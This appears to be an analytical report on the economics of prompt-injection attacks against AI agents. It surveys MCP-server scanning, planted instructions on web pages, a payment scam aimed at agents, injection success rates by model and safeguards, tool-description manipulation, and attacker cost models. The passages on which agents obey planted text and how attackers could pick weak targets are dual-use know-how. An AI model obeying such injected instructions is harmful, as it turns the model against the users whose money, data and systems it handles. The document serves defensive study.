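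### Scanning for tools and credentials

A server that gives an agent its tools can be more valuable to an attacker than the model. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to databases, files and other software. Anyone who can connect to an unprotected MCP server can list everything it offers.

*Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examines 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no AI software. The host received about 200 requests aimed at AI systems. Scanners at 49 addresses sent a correctly formed MCP greeting, more addresses than for any other category of scanning in the logs. If an MCP server had answered, the next step would have been to ask what tools it offered.

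Other requests looked for files in which coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor keep settings and passwords. For some of the password files, the scanners only checked whether the file existed, without trying to download it. Santander Pelaez takes this as a sign of a very large campaign, because what this saves per request only matters to somebody who expects nearly every server not to have the file. This is the same reasoning as in Herley's model, applied to a cost of a fraction of a cent.

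Pillar's decoys recorded similar activity. By the end of January 2026, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of their attack traffic, and Pillar attributes them to a different group from the one reselling access. Techzine's account suggests that this group wanted a way into companies' internal systems. If so, the searches are more relevant to the risk to AI agents than the theft of computing power is. But Pillar inferred the aim from what MCP servers can reach, and the account describes no theft that followed.

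The scanners in these logs searched for things a program can check immediately, such as an open port, a missing password or a file in the wrong place. These checks don't show how a model would respond to a planted instruction. An agent that resists injection very well can still have its tools exposed on the same machine.

### How many of the scanners are criminals

Security researchers scan the internet too, and their requests can look the same as an attacker's. GreyNoise's decoys recorded a second campaign, in which the senders tried to make servers contact an outside address. The requests came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries and peaked at 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise thought researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably responsible, because the senders confirmed their successes through a public service that security testers commonly use.

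Zenity acknowledges the same difficulty. It argues that the scanners it observed were mostly malicious. Its evidence is their volume and that several security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. But an address can be flagged just for scanning a lot. In its report on the three operators, Zenity treats the absence of flags as a reason for extra scrutiny, so it is hard to know what evidence would have led it to consider an address harmless.

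Some bait on the internet is also aimed at attackers. *Hunting for AI Hackers* describes vulnerable-looking servers containing planted instructions meant to reveal whether an intruder was an AI agent. The servers were listed on Shodan and Censys to attract more visitors. Someone who found one in a scan could easily mistake it for a criminal's trap.

Request totals are also a poor measure of how many attackers there were, because one badly written program can produce tens of thousands of requests. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, which suggests broader interest than GreyNoise's total, most of which came from two addresses. Address counts can mislead too, because one person can rent or hijack many addresses.

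GreyNoise, Zenity, Wiz, Pillar and Symantec all sell security products or services, which alarming numbers help them sell. Scanning also reaches ordinary servers in the SANS logs, a useful check on these companies' figures, but at about 14 AI-related requests a day, compared with nearly 900 sessions a day across Pillar's decoys. Pillar may have run many decoys, and a session can differ from a request. Screening would also produce part of the gap, because a scanner has no reason to return to a server that doesn't answer, and a decoy that answers will attract follow-up visits.

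Decoys record only what is done to them, and they mostly imitate servers that anyone on the internet can reach. A criminal who emails a company's inbox agent or chats with its customer assistant would leave no trace in the decoys' logs.

### Instructions planted on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) measured how common planted instructions are on the public web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. They found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, for a total of 15,387.

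Most of the wording was copied. The researchers grouped the instructions into 363 templates, each covering texts that differ only in details, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of cases. The most common template told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Another, which told it to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appeared on about half of the 2,042 sites in the combined data. A single operator or shared software could explain this, so the number of sites probably overstates the number of people involved.

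The researchers also judged what each instruction was for. Some had more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
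| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Thieves wrote very few of these planted instructions. In the web crawl, about 81% came from the site's own operator, and only 1.8% from users posting comments. Website owners who resent companies collecting their text to train AI seem to have written many of them, and job applicants, advertisers and pranksters wrote others. Planted instructions aren't always hostile. For example, Unit 42's report on malicious web pages opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the report.

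The 3,096 instructions meant to reveal AI visitors are the closest thing to a probe on these pages. Most are requests to include a particular phrase in a reply, so that a site can spot an automated job application or forum post. Another 598 are traps meant to get the agent to do something revealing, such as contacting an outside address. One was a request for the agent's model name and the answer to an addition problem. Khodayari and colleagues classify all of these as defensive, and the places where they appear support that. But an attacker could use the same text to learn which visitors obey and which model they claim to run.

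Most of the instructions had been in place for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction. An attacker testing wording against current models would probably change it more often.

### How often models obey the planted text

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these instructions on 13 models. They gave each model the page in four formats, asked for a summary, and checked whether the model followed the planted text instead. The models did so in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), and results varied by class of model.

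| Class of model | Models tested | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 3 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium | 5 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 3 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed (size not public) | 2 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The small models were clearly weaker. The other differences are based on few cases, since the large models obeyed 14 times and the medium ones 12 times. The two closed models were GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, so that row is weak evidence about closed models in general.

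The format of the page mattered as much as the model. When the researchers reduced pages to plain text, the models followed the page's instructions 3.9% of the time, and the small models did so 8% of the time. With the page's code left in, the overall rate was 1.1%. The code often shows that a passage was hidden from human readers, which may make a model less likely to follow it. The code also makes the page much longer, and some models failed because the input was too long for them. An attacker who identified an agent's model would still not know how the agent's software converts web pages.

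These rates are for crude text and a harmless task, so they can't be used to predict how often a carefully written attack would work on an agent with tools. In six cases, a model warned about the injection and then obeyed it.

Google ran a similar search on several monthly copies of the web, each containing 2–3 billion pages. It found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one that lured them to a page that never finished loading. The malicious cases included a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Most appeared to be experiments by individual website owners, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

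Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase could be a handful of pages or several hundred. The company expects attacks to increase in number and quality, since agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs.

Neither search could detect a page that shows its instructions only to selected agents, as Zychlinski's did. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When they went back in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the visible part of pages had disappeared. They used an ordinary browser to check whether the sites were treating automated visitors differently, and recorded these instructions as removed. That check can't rule out that a site was still showing them to one particular agent.

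### Pages that ask agents to pay

Khodayari and colleagues listed no separate category for payments among the instructions they found. By July 2026, however, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* had documented a scam aimed at agents that can spend money. The page posed as documentation for programming software. The scammers filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error might find it. They also hid text saying that fixing the error required a $3 licence, with a link for card payments and an option to pay about the same in cryptocurrency.

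Zscaler traced the page to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with ten projects that linked to similar pages. Their subjects included restaurant reservations, limited-edition trainers, visa applications and image downloads. People might give an agent any of these tasks, and several involve paying for something. The attackers therefore seem to have chosen bait to suit the tasks agents are given, although they could not know which agents would visit.

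Zscaler tested whether the scam could work by building an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and running it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it tried each model, so the other 22 may not be immune.

The low price is consistent with Herley's argument about absurd emails, because the owner of this page does no work for each visitor and so has no reason to put sceptics off. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that it may be deliberate, since a few dollars would fall within most agents' spending limits and wouldn't trigger fraud alerts.

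There is no evidence that the scam has earned anything from agents. The cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the page requested, so they may have come from an earlier fraud. The page also showed human programmers the same payment options.

Zscaler found a second site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to rank it as the official address. None of the 26 models believed this when Zscaler also gave them the real site. GPT-5.4 was fooled when it saw the fake alongside other web pages but not the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fooled when it saw only the fake. Mascellino (2026) notes that susceptibility depended heavily on what else the model had been given. An attacker would therefore find it hard to identify in advance which model would be vulnerable in which situation.

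Criminals may be preparing for more of this. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they were developing tools for planting instructions aimed at AI agents. Like exploit kits, ready-made tools would matter because many people could use an attack without each having to write one. Exploit kits also screened visitors automatically, but attackers can skip screening when showing a page to every visitor takes no extra effort.

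### Selection by resistance to injection

A record would show that attackers select agents by their resistance only if it included both a test of whether an agent obeys and a full attack that depends on the result. Only Wiz has evidence that comes close to this. It saw commands that it attributes to prompt injection on decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, which people use to build agents and workflows or to chat with models. A command made the server look up an internet address that the attacker controlled. The address included a code unique to that target, so the attacker could tell which server had run the command.

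Once the lookup had confirmed that the commands worked, the attackers had the server download more commands. Successful sessions ended with the installation of cryptocurrency mining software. An agent could pass the test only if it obeyed the text and had a tool for running commands, which is nearly everything an attacker needs to know to use it for mining.

One reason for doubt is that Wiz didn't capture the injected text. It reconstructed the likely wording from public examples, so an ordinary software flaw might have let the attackers run the same commands. Another is that the lookups often went through the type of testing service that led GreyNoise to suspect researchers, though researchers would be unlikely to install miners. Splitting the attack in two also has advantages unrelated to selection. Wiz notes that the split keeps the malicious part out of the server's logs and lets the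 attacker change that part later.

Most importantly, Wiz doesn't report what happened to the decoys that failed the test. If the attackers left those decoys alone, they were using the test to choose targets. If they kept trying other wording, or sent the rest of the attack regardless, they were closer to attacking every agent and using the test only to see which ones responded.

The other candidates are weaker. Alibaba Cloud's request for agents' details led to no known attack. Khodayari and colleagues found only 19 instructions under a label naming ChatGPT and 19 under one naming OpenAI, with each label covering eight pages. Whoever wrote the instructions evidently had one company's systems in mind, but nothing suggests that they had tested those systems and found them weak.

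One explanation for the lack of evidence is that attackers who broadcast planted text do not need to select targets this way. Thieves who do screen servers want computing power and keys, so resistance to injection hardly matters to them. It would matter more to someone attacking customer assistants or inbox agents one at a time, but decoys and web crawls cover those systems worst.

A decoy can also fail to record the behaviour it is meant to capture. If it only imitates a model and never obeys a test instruction, an attacker looking for obedient agents will send the test and leave, and the log will contain just one more harmless-looking request. Companies could get better evidence by running real agents as decoys, with identical tools but models of different strength, and comparing how many attackers return to each.

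## How widely agents differ in vulnerability, and whether one attack fits many

Testing AI agents for weakness helps an attacker only if some are clearly weaker than others. Published tests suggest that they are, with success rates for indirect prompt injection ranging from a fraction of a percent to more than 80%. But much of that range comes from the tests, which differ in how hard the attackers tried, how many attempts they had and whether the agent had its safeguards on, so it only makes sense to compare figures from the same test.

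### Recent success rates

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. It works with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and model developers to turn the results into a benchmark. The September 2026 edition has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacks are meant to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Gray Swan picked 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between the models in its competitions.

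Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often an attacker would find a successful attack within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

People worked hard on these attacks, but they aimed them at other models. Gray Swan ran the three models without Anthropic's special protections against injection but left the ordinary misuse filters on. In some scenarios, those filters pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the figures partly reflect that model's behavior. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, after these tests.

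Even results reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, less than half the September figure. Both figures are for Opus 5, but between the two, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and changed which filters were on.

In OpenAI's tests, success rates differed far more between indirect and direct attacks than between three models in the same series. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. When OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, attacked Sol directly through the chat, only about 0.05% of attacks succeeded. The direct and indirect attacks weren't the same, so the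 route doesn't explain the whole gap.

A determined expert can succeed much more often than these averages suggest. The Decoder also reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, though with a sample that size the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Two months later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Willison, Rehberger puts its success rate at 80%. The attack worked against "auto mode", a default setting that checks incoming content for injections and blocks actions that look dangerous. Both results can be right because they concern different products, and because an expert needs to find only one attack that works, while a benchmark averages over many that mostly fail.

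### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − q)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the attacker needs about 690 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success.

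In practice, success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table below compares its predictions with measurements from Anthropic's card, CAISI, VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Each row is a separate test, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

| Test | Success on 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
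| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude model from October 2024, CAISI | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |

The formula does fairly well for a few attempts at a low success rate but badly for many attempts, most likely because an average hides large differences between tasks. CAISI's 57% was an average over five tasks. If an attack worked 71% of the time on four of them and never on the fifth, the average would be 57%. After 25 attempts on each task, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded on the first four and still have failed on the fifth, for a success rate of 80%. The real pattern was probably less simple, but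 CAISI did find that attacks succeeded far more often on some tasks than on others.

Repeating the same attack is likely to bring diminishing returns. In the test of Opus 4.5, the first attempt had a 4.7% chance of success. After ten attempts, 66.4% of the attacks had not succeeded, and after 100 attempts 37% had not. Those figures imply an average chance of about 0.65% for each attempt from the eleventh to the hundredth. An attacker who has failed ten times may do better by moving to another agent, if that agent differs in a way that affects its vulnerability. An agent that runs the same model on the same task may resist for the same reason.

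Real attackers can reword an attack after each failure instead of relying on a fixed set, so their later attempts should succeed more often than those in a benchmark. But the agent's owner may notice the failures and block the attacker.

### Versions, safeguards and tasks

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's test results from earlier in 2026, gives success rates against three models working in a browser, with and without safeguards.

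| Model | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 0% |

The safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.6 about elevenfold. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, a later model, cut them more than a hundredfold without any safeguards. The hundredfold figure is imprecise because only one attack in 148 succeeded against Mythos Preview, but the difference is very large. Opus 4.6 was also more vulnerable than Sonnet 4.6, although Opus is the more capable model line, so an attacker can't assume that a more expensive model is harder to manipulate.

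The latest version isn't always the most resistant to attack. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 did better than any earlier model on Gray Swan's benchmark, but scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests. On coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the target, had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

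The same model can also be safe at one task and vulnerable at another. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, about one attempt in six succeeded. Safeguards helped less against a persistent attacker there, lowering the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Fable 5.1 is much more robust, but most of the successful attacks on it also came when it operated a screen. This pattern is useful to attackers because an agent's task is often easier to see than its model.

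Companies can add their own filters around a model. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a program that scans text for injections with another that checks whether the agent is still doing what its user asked. According to VentureBeat, the two together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, the public benchmark that CAISI also used. Attackers who know the filter may succeed more often than the benchmark's attacks, so the tenfold improvement may not hold in practice.

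### Models from different developers

Vulnerability to even a very simple attack can also vary by developer. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents choose between tools that do the same job, such as five weather services. Agents choose mostly by reading each tool's name and description, which the tool's provider writes. A dishonest provider can therefore attract more agents by changing the text.

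The researchers tested six models on ten kinds of task, with five tools for each and 100 user requests per tool. They tried two ways of promoting a tool. One added a fixed short passage to the description, which called the tool the most effective and claimed that OpenAI and many users trusted it. The other, ToolTweak, had a language model rewrite the tool's name and description ten times, with feedback after each round on how often agents picked the tool. The researchers kept the best version.

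| Model | Unaltered tool | Fixed passage added | Rewritten by ToolTweak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 38.1% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 56.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 61.3% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 68.7% | 81.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 89.5% | 50.7% |

Each of five equivalent tools should get about 20% of the requests, and the unaltered ones did. The fixed passage roughly doubled that share on Llama and more than quadrupled it on Grok.

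The results for ToolTweak are harder to interpret because each model wrote the attacks on itself. Llama's figure may be low because the model is hard to influence, or because it is bad at writing persuasive descriptions. The fixed passage avoids this problem because all six models received the same text.

The ranking of models by susceptibility also changes with the attack. Grok was by far the most susceptible to the fixed passage, while DeepSeek was the most susceptible to ToolTweak. An attacker who ranked models with one attack could pick the wrong targets for another. The models are old by now. A malicious provider who got an agent to choose its weather service would also still need that tool to do something harmful.

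*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tested a more dangerous situation, in which several agents work together and one works against the others. In one set-up, the agents shared a personal assistant's work, including research, calendar entries and bank transfers. The hostile agent couldn't take the harmful action itself, so it had to persuade another agent to do it while appearing to do its normal job. The benchmark has 238 harmful actions, and attacks succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

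More capable models were more likely to go along with the hostile agent. Text planted from outside was much less effective, so an attacker who has already taken over one agent is in a much better position than an outsider. If a company's agents trust each other's messages, its exposure may depend more on the agent that is easiest to take over than on the average agent.

### Weaknesses that a better model leaves in place

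Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied the software around the model in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They tested four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer and can install add-ons, called skills, from strangers. OpenClaw is designed for as many features as possible, IronClaw for security and Nanobot for a small codebase. NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a protected environment.

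Despite these different aims, the four agents shared important flaws. All of them mixed trusted instructions with untrusted content in the text they gave the model. They also controlled file access at the same privilege level as they processed input, whereas an operating system normally separates these functions. As a result, nothing with higher authority could stop a manipulated agent from reaching the files. The agents' written security rules were only advice to the model, and later text could override them.

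Switching to a more robust model might make an injection less likely to work, but it wouldn't fix these flaws or ordinary bugs. Security researchers have catalogued more than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical.

Pirch and colleagues think established methods from operating systems could fix many of the problems, but they found that running the agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

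The tests suggest that vulnerability usually varies more between versions and configurations than between current models from competing developers. The largest measured gap in obedience is between an older and a newer model from one company. Safeguards made a roughly tenfold difference in two tests, and Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one type of task but failed often in another. The gaps between developers were mostly two- or threefold. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative importance of versions and safeguards, because the tests of different developers used attacks that often worked, and a success rate of 40% cannot rise tenfold.

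An agent's configuration probably matters most for the attacker's profit, because the agent's permissions limit what the attacker can take. Recent models rarely obey an attacker's instructions, so most of the remaining differences in vulnerability among agents that run them are likely to come from what each agent can do and what checks its actions.

### How far one attack travels

An attack is most likely to work on the model it was written for. Anthropic notes that models included in Gray Swan's competitions typically do worse on the resulting benchmark than other models, because participants tailored their attacks to them, so it leaves those models out of its results. The low rates for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are evidence that old attacks, even those Gray Swan selected because they transfer best, carry over poorly to these newer models.

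A new version of a model can resist old attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. The Claude model that CAISI tested was much more resistant to known attacks than the previous version, but CAISI's tailored attacks still worked, including in settings they weren't written for. An attack may therefore transfer better between deployments of one model than between versions of it.

Persuasive text may work on more models than commands do. In the ToolTweak experiment, the same fixed passage worked on all six models, and Sneh and colleagues report that their rewritten tool descriptions transferred well between open and closed models. The text looked like ordinary marketing. Developers may find it hard to train a model to ignore such text, since an agent has to rely on descriptions to choose a tool.

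A low average can also hide a few attacks that work very well. A success rate of 0.1% could mean every attack works once in a thousand attempts, or that one attack in a thousand works every time. The second is much worse for defenders, because an attacker can try many attacks on their own copy of the model and send out only the one that works. Rehberger's result against Opus 5 suggests that highly effective attacks exist even against models with very low average attack success rates.

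### Many deployments, few models

Most of the products in Staufer and colleagues' index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so an attack on one of these model families can have many potential targets.

The number of agents vulnerable to one attack depends on how many share a model and how well the attack transfers to other models. Suppose 10,000 agents read a planted email. The attack works 30% of the time on the model the attacker wrote it for, and one agent in five has permissions that allow the harmful action. The table shows the expected number of victims.

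| | Works 3% of the time on other models | Works 30% of the time on all models |
|---|---|---|
| Half the agents run the targeted model | 330 | 600 |
| Agents are spread equally over 20 models | 87 | 600 |

Having many agents run on one model nearly quadruples the number of victims if attacks transfer poorly between models, but makes no difference if they transfer perfectly. It also makes it worth spending more on an attack, because the attacker can spread the cost over more victims, and a sensible attacker will start with the most widely used model.

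Counting agents by model family overstates how many share a weakness. In the same example, suppose half the agents run one family but are spread equally across five versions of it. If the attack works 30% of the time on one of those versions and 3% of the time on all other agents, the number of victims falls from 330 to 114. Older versions may still be attractive targets, because attacks on them are already known and the model will not improve until the owner replaces it.

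If nearly all the agents within reach run the same version of a model, an attacker wastes effort by identifying it again for each target. The attacker would learn more by checking which agents can make payments without approval.

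## When screening agents pays

By checking an AI agent before attacking it, an attacker can avoid wasting effort on one that would yield nothing. But checking also takes resources, and an imperfect check rejects some agents that would have been worth attacking. Whether screening is worthwhile depends largely on how much a failed attack costs, and AI is making many attacks cheaper.

### Adding a probe to the model

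In Herley's model, where d is the share of viable targets, G the net gain from each and C the loss on any other target, attacking everyone returns, per target,

dG − (1 − d)C.

Now suppose the attacker first sends every target a probe that costs c, and attacks only those that pass. A share s of the viable targets pass, along with a share f of the others. The return per target becomes

−c + dsG − (1 − d)fC.

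Subtracting the first return from the second shows that screening is better when

(1 − d)(1 − f)C > c + d(1 − s)G.

The left side is what the attacker saves by not attacking the non-viable targets that fail the probe. The right side is the cost of the probe plus the gains lost on viable targets that fail it.

The figures in this table are invented. One agent in a hundred is viable and would bring in $50. The probe costs one cent. It passes 90% of viable agents and 5% of the others.

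| Return per target | A failed attack costs $2 | A failed attack costs 2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking everyone | −$1.48 | $0.48 |
| Screening first | $0.34 | $0.44 |

At $2 a failure, screening turns a loss into a profit. At two cents, the attacker earns more by attacking everyone.

Screening agents and attacking all of them earn the same when a failed attack costs about 6.4 cents. For each agent probed, the attacker spends one cent on the probe and loses an average of five cents in gains missed through the probe's mistakes. Because of those missed gains, even a free probe wouldn't be worth using if a failure cost less than about 5.3 cents. Attacking every agent loses money once a failure costs more than about 51 cents, and screening loses money above about $8.90.

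This kind of screening is less attractive when the attacker gains more from each viable agent. If each viable agent were worth $5,000, missing one in ten of them would cost the attacker $5 per agent probed. Screening would then pay only if a failed attack cost more than about $5.30.

These comparisons assume that the attacker can afford to attack every agent. An attacker with little money and plenty of targets should care more about the return on each dollar, which favours screening. Even at two cents an attack, each dollar returns about $39 with screening and $24 without. But $1,000 pays for 50,000 attacks at that price, which may be more than the number of agents available to attack.

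### How cheap break-ins have become

In early 2025, AI could find flaws in little-used software, but not cheaply enough for criminals to profit. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed a flaw in 19. Only three of the flaws were severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. Companies with millions of users paid an average of $501 for reports of the same type of flaw, so the researchers thought flaws in such small programs were very unlikely to be worth exploiting yet.

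The $270 also leaves out the work of checking the 54 reports by hand. An attacker who paid someone $20 to check each one would spend another $1,080, mostly on false alarms. Later that year, ARTEMIS, an AI agent from Stanford, searched the university's own systems for flaws. According to Euronews (2025), 82% of its reports were valid, and it outperformed nine of ten human testers. Carlini and colleagues expect the cost of false alarms to fall to almost zero once models can test the flaws on their own.

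Besides finding flaws, models can now carry out many attacks. Wiz and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* tested three models from 2025 on ten websites built with weaknesses modelled on real cases. The models broke into nine. Counting failed runs, each success cost less than $1 on six of the sites and between $1 and $10 on the other three. When the models had to search the whole domain instead of a single site, they broke into fewer sites and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site and were less likely to follow up promising leads.

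In *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, Goldman (2026) overstates the results of this research by concluding that criminals no longer need to choose their targets carefully. Every site in the test had a weakness, so the figures leave out the cost of attacking sites that have none. Costs also at least doubled when the models had to choose for themselves, so an attacker who already knows where to look still has an advantage.

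A recent criminal campaign gives a better idea of how much failed attempts cost. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could watch because the hacker had accidentally left Cairn, the program running the agents, exposed to the internet. A reprint in Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), says the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and that a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated the model fees at $5,000, or about $50 per break-in.

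The campaign cost about $4 per site tried and breached about one site in twelve. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a similar figure of about $5 per project. The targets were ordinary websites, so the campaign provides little evidence of how often attacks on AI agents would succeed.

At $4 a site, screening could still have helped. Suppose the hacker had a ten-cent probe that passed 90% of the sites the agents could break into and 20% of the rest. Screening all 1,200 sites and attacking only those that passed would have led to 90 break-ins for about $1,400, instead of 100 for $5,000. With no other sites to try, saving $3,600 would justify losing ten break-ins only if each was worth less than about $360. If there were plenty of other sites, spending the same $5,000 on screening and attacking more of them would have led to about 320 break-ins.

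Attackers also need less skill than they used to. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that agents available in April 2026 made hacking much more accessible to people without special expertise. An earlier study, also by RAND, found that help from AI made no statistically significant difference to participants.

Chatbots reduce scammers' need to filter out sceptical replies because they can carry on conversations with little human effort. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) also expected more people to fall for a subtle chatbot than for a Nigerian prince. In the model, chatbots therefore lower C and may raise d, and both changes make it more attractive to pursue everyone who replies.

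Some experimental evidence supports this. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied scams in which the scammer builds a relationship before proposing a fake investment. Building trust takes most of the labour. In a week-long experiment, 46% of participants did what an AI partner asked, compared with 18% for a human partner. But the experiment had only 22 participants and covered only the stages before a scammer asks for an investment (Wired, *AI scammers are better at building trust than humans*, 2026).

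### What a failed attack still costs

Model fees may be a small part of what a failed attack costs. Spending $50 in model fees to break into a website is a loss if the site has nothing to take. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the October hacker stole, and one victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the affected site held only product support information. If one break-in in ten brought in money, the model fees would come to $500 for each break-in that did.

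When breaking in is cheap but cashing out is expensive, an attacker can use the attack itself as the probe. Suppose an attack costs two cents and gets into every viable agent and 5% of the others, and the attacker then wastes $2 of work on each worthless agent it gets into. If one agent in a hundred is viable and worth $50, the attacker earns about 38 cents per target. The attacker sends the attack to every agent and then chooses which of the compromised ones to exploit, as the email hijackers did.

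AI can also do some of this sorting. Carlini and colleagues tested it on half a million emails from 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company Enron. An ordinary program found just over 300 passwords for $1.50. A language model found more than 600, with fewer false alarms, for $60 to $100. Finding blackmail material required a stronger model, which would have cost several thousand dollars to run on the whole collection. The researchers expected prices to keep falling, since a model that beat the original GPT-4 at finding passwords already cost less than a hundredth as much.

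Collecting the money can still be difficult. In another of their tests, a model operated a bank's website well enough to send $500, for about $3 in fees. A real thief would also have needed to get past the second confirmation that the bank requires from customers before paying a new recipient. The blogger lucavauda similarly notes that if one step of a multi-step attack is impossible, the attack will fail no matter how many cheap attempts are made.

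Extortionists have also had trouble at this stage. Satter, a Reuters reporter, described a group that used the AI coding tool Cursor in its break-ins. The group named at least one victim on its leak site, which typically means a ransom attempt has failed. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an attack in which the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom. The attacker had also encrypted the data irreversibly, so the victim had little reason to pay.

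Cryptocurrency mining avoids these problems. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes mining on a compromised server that also appeared to have access to Amazon's paid AI models.

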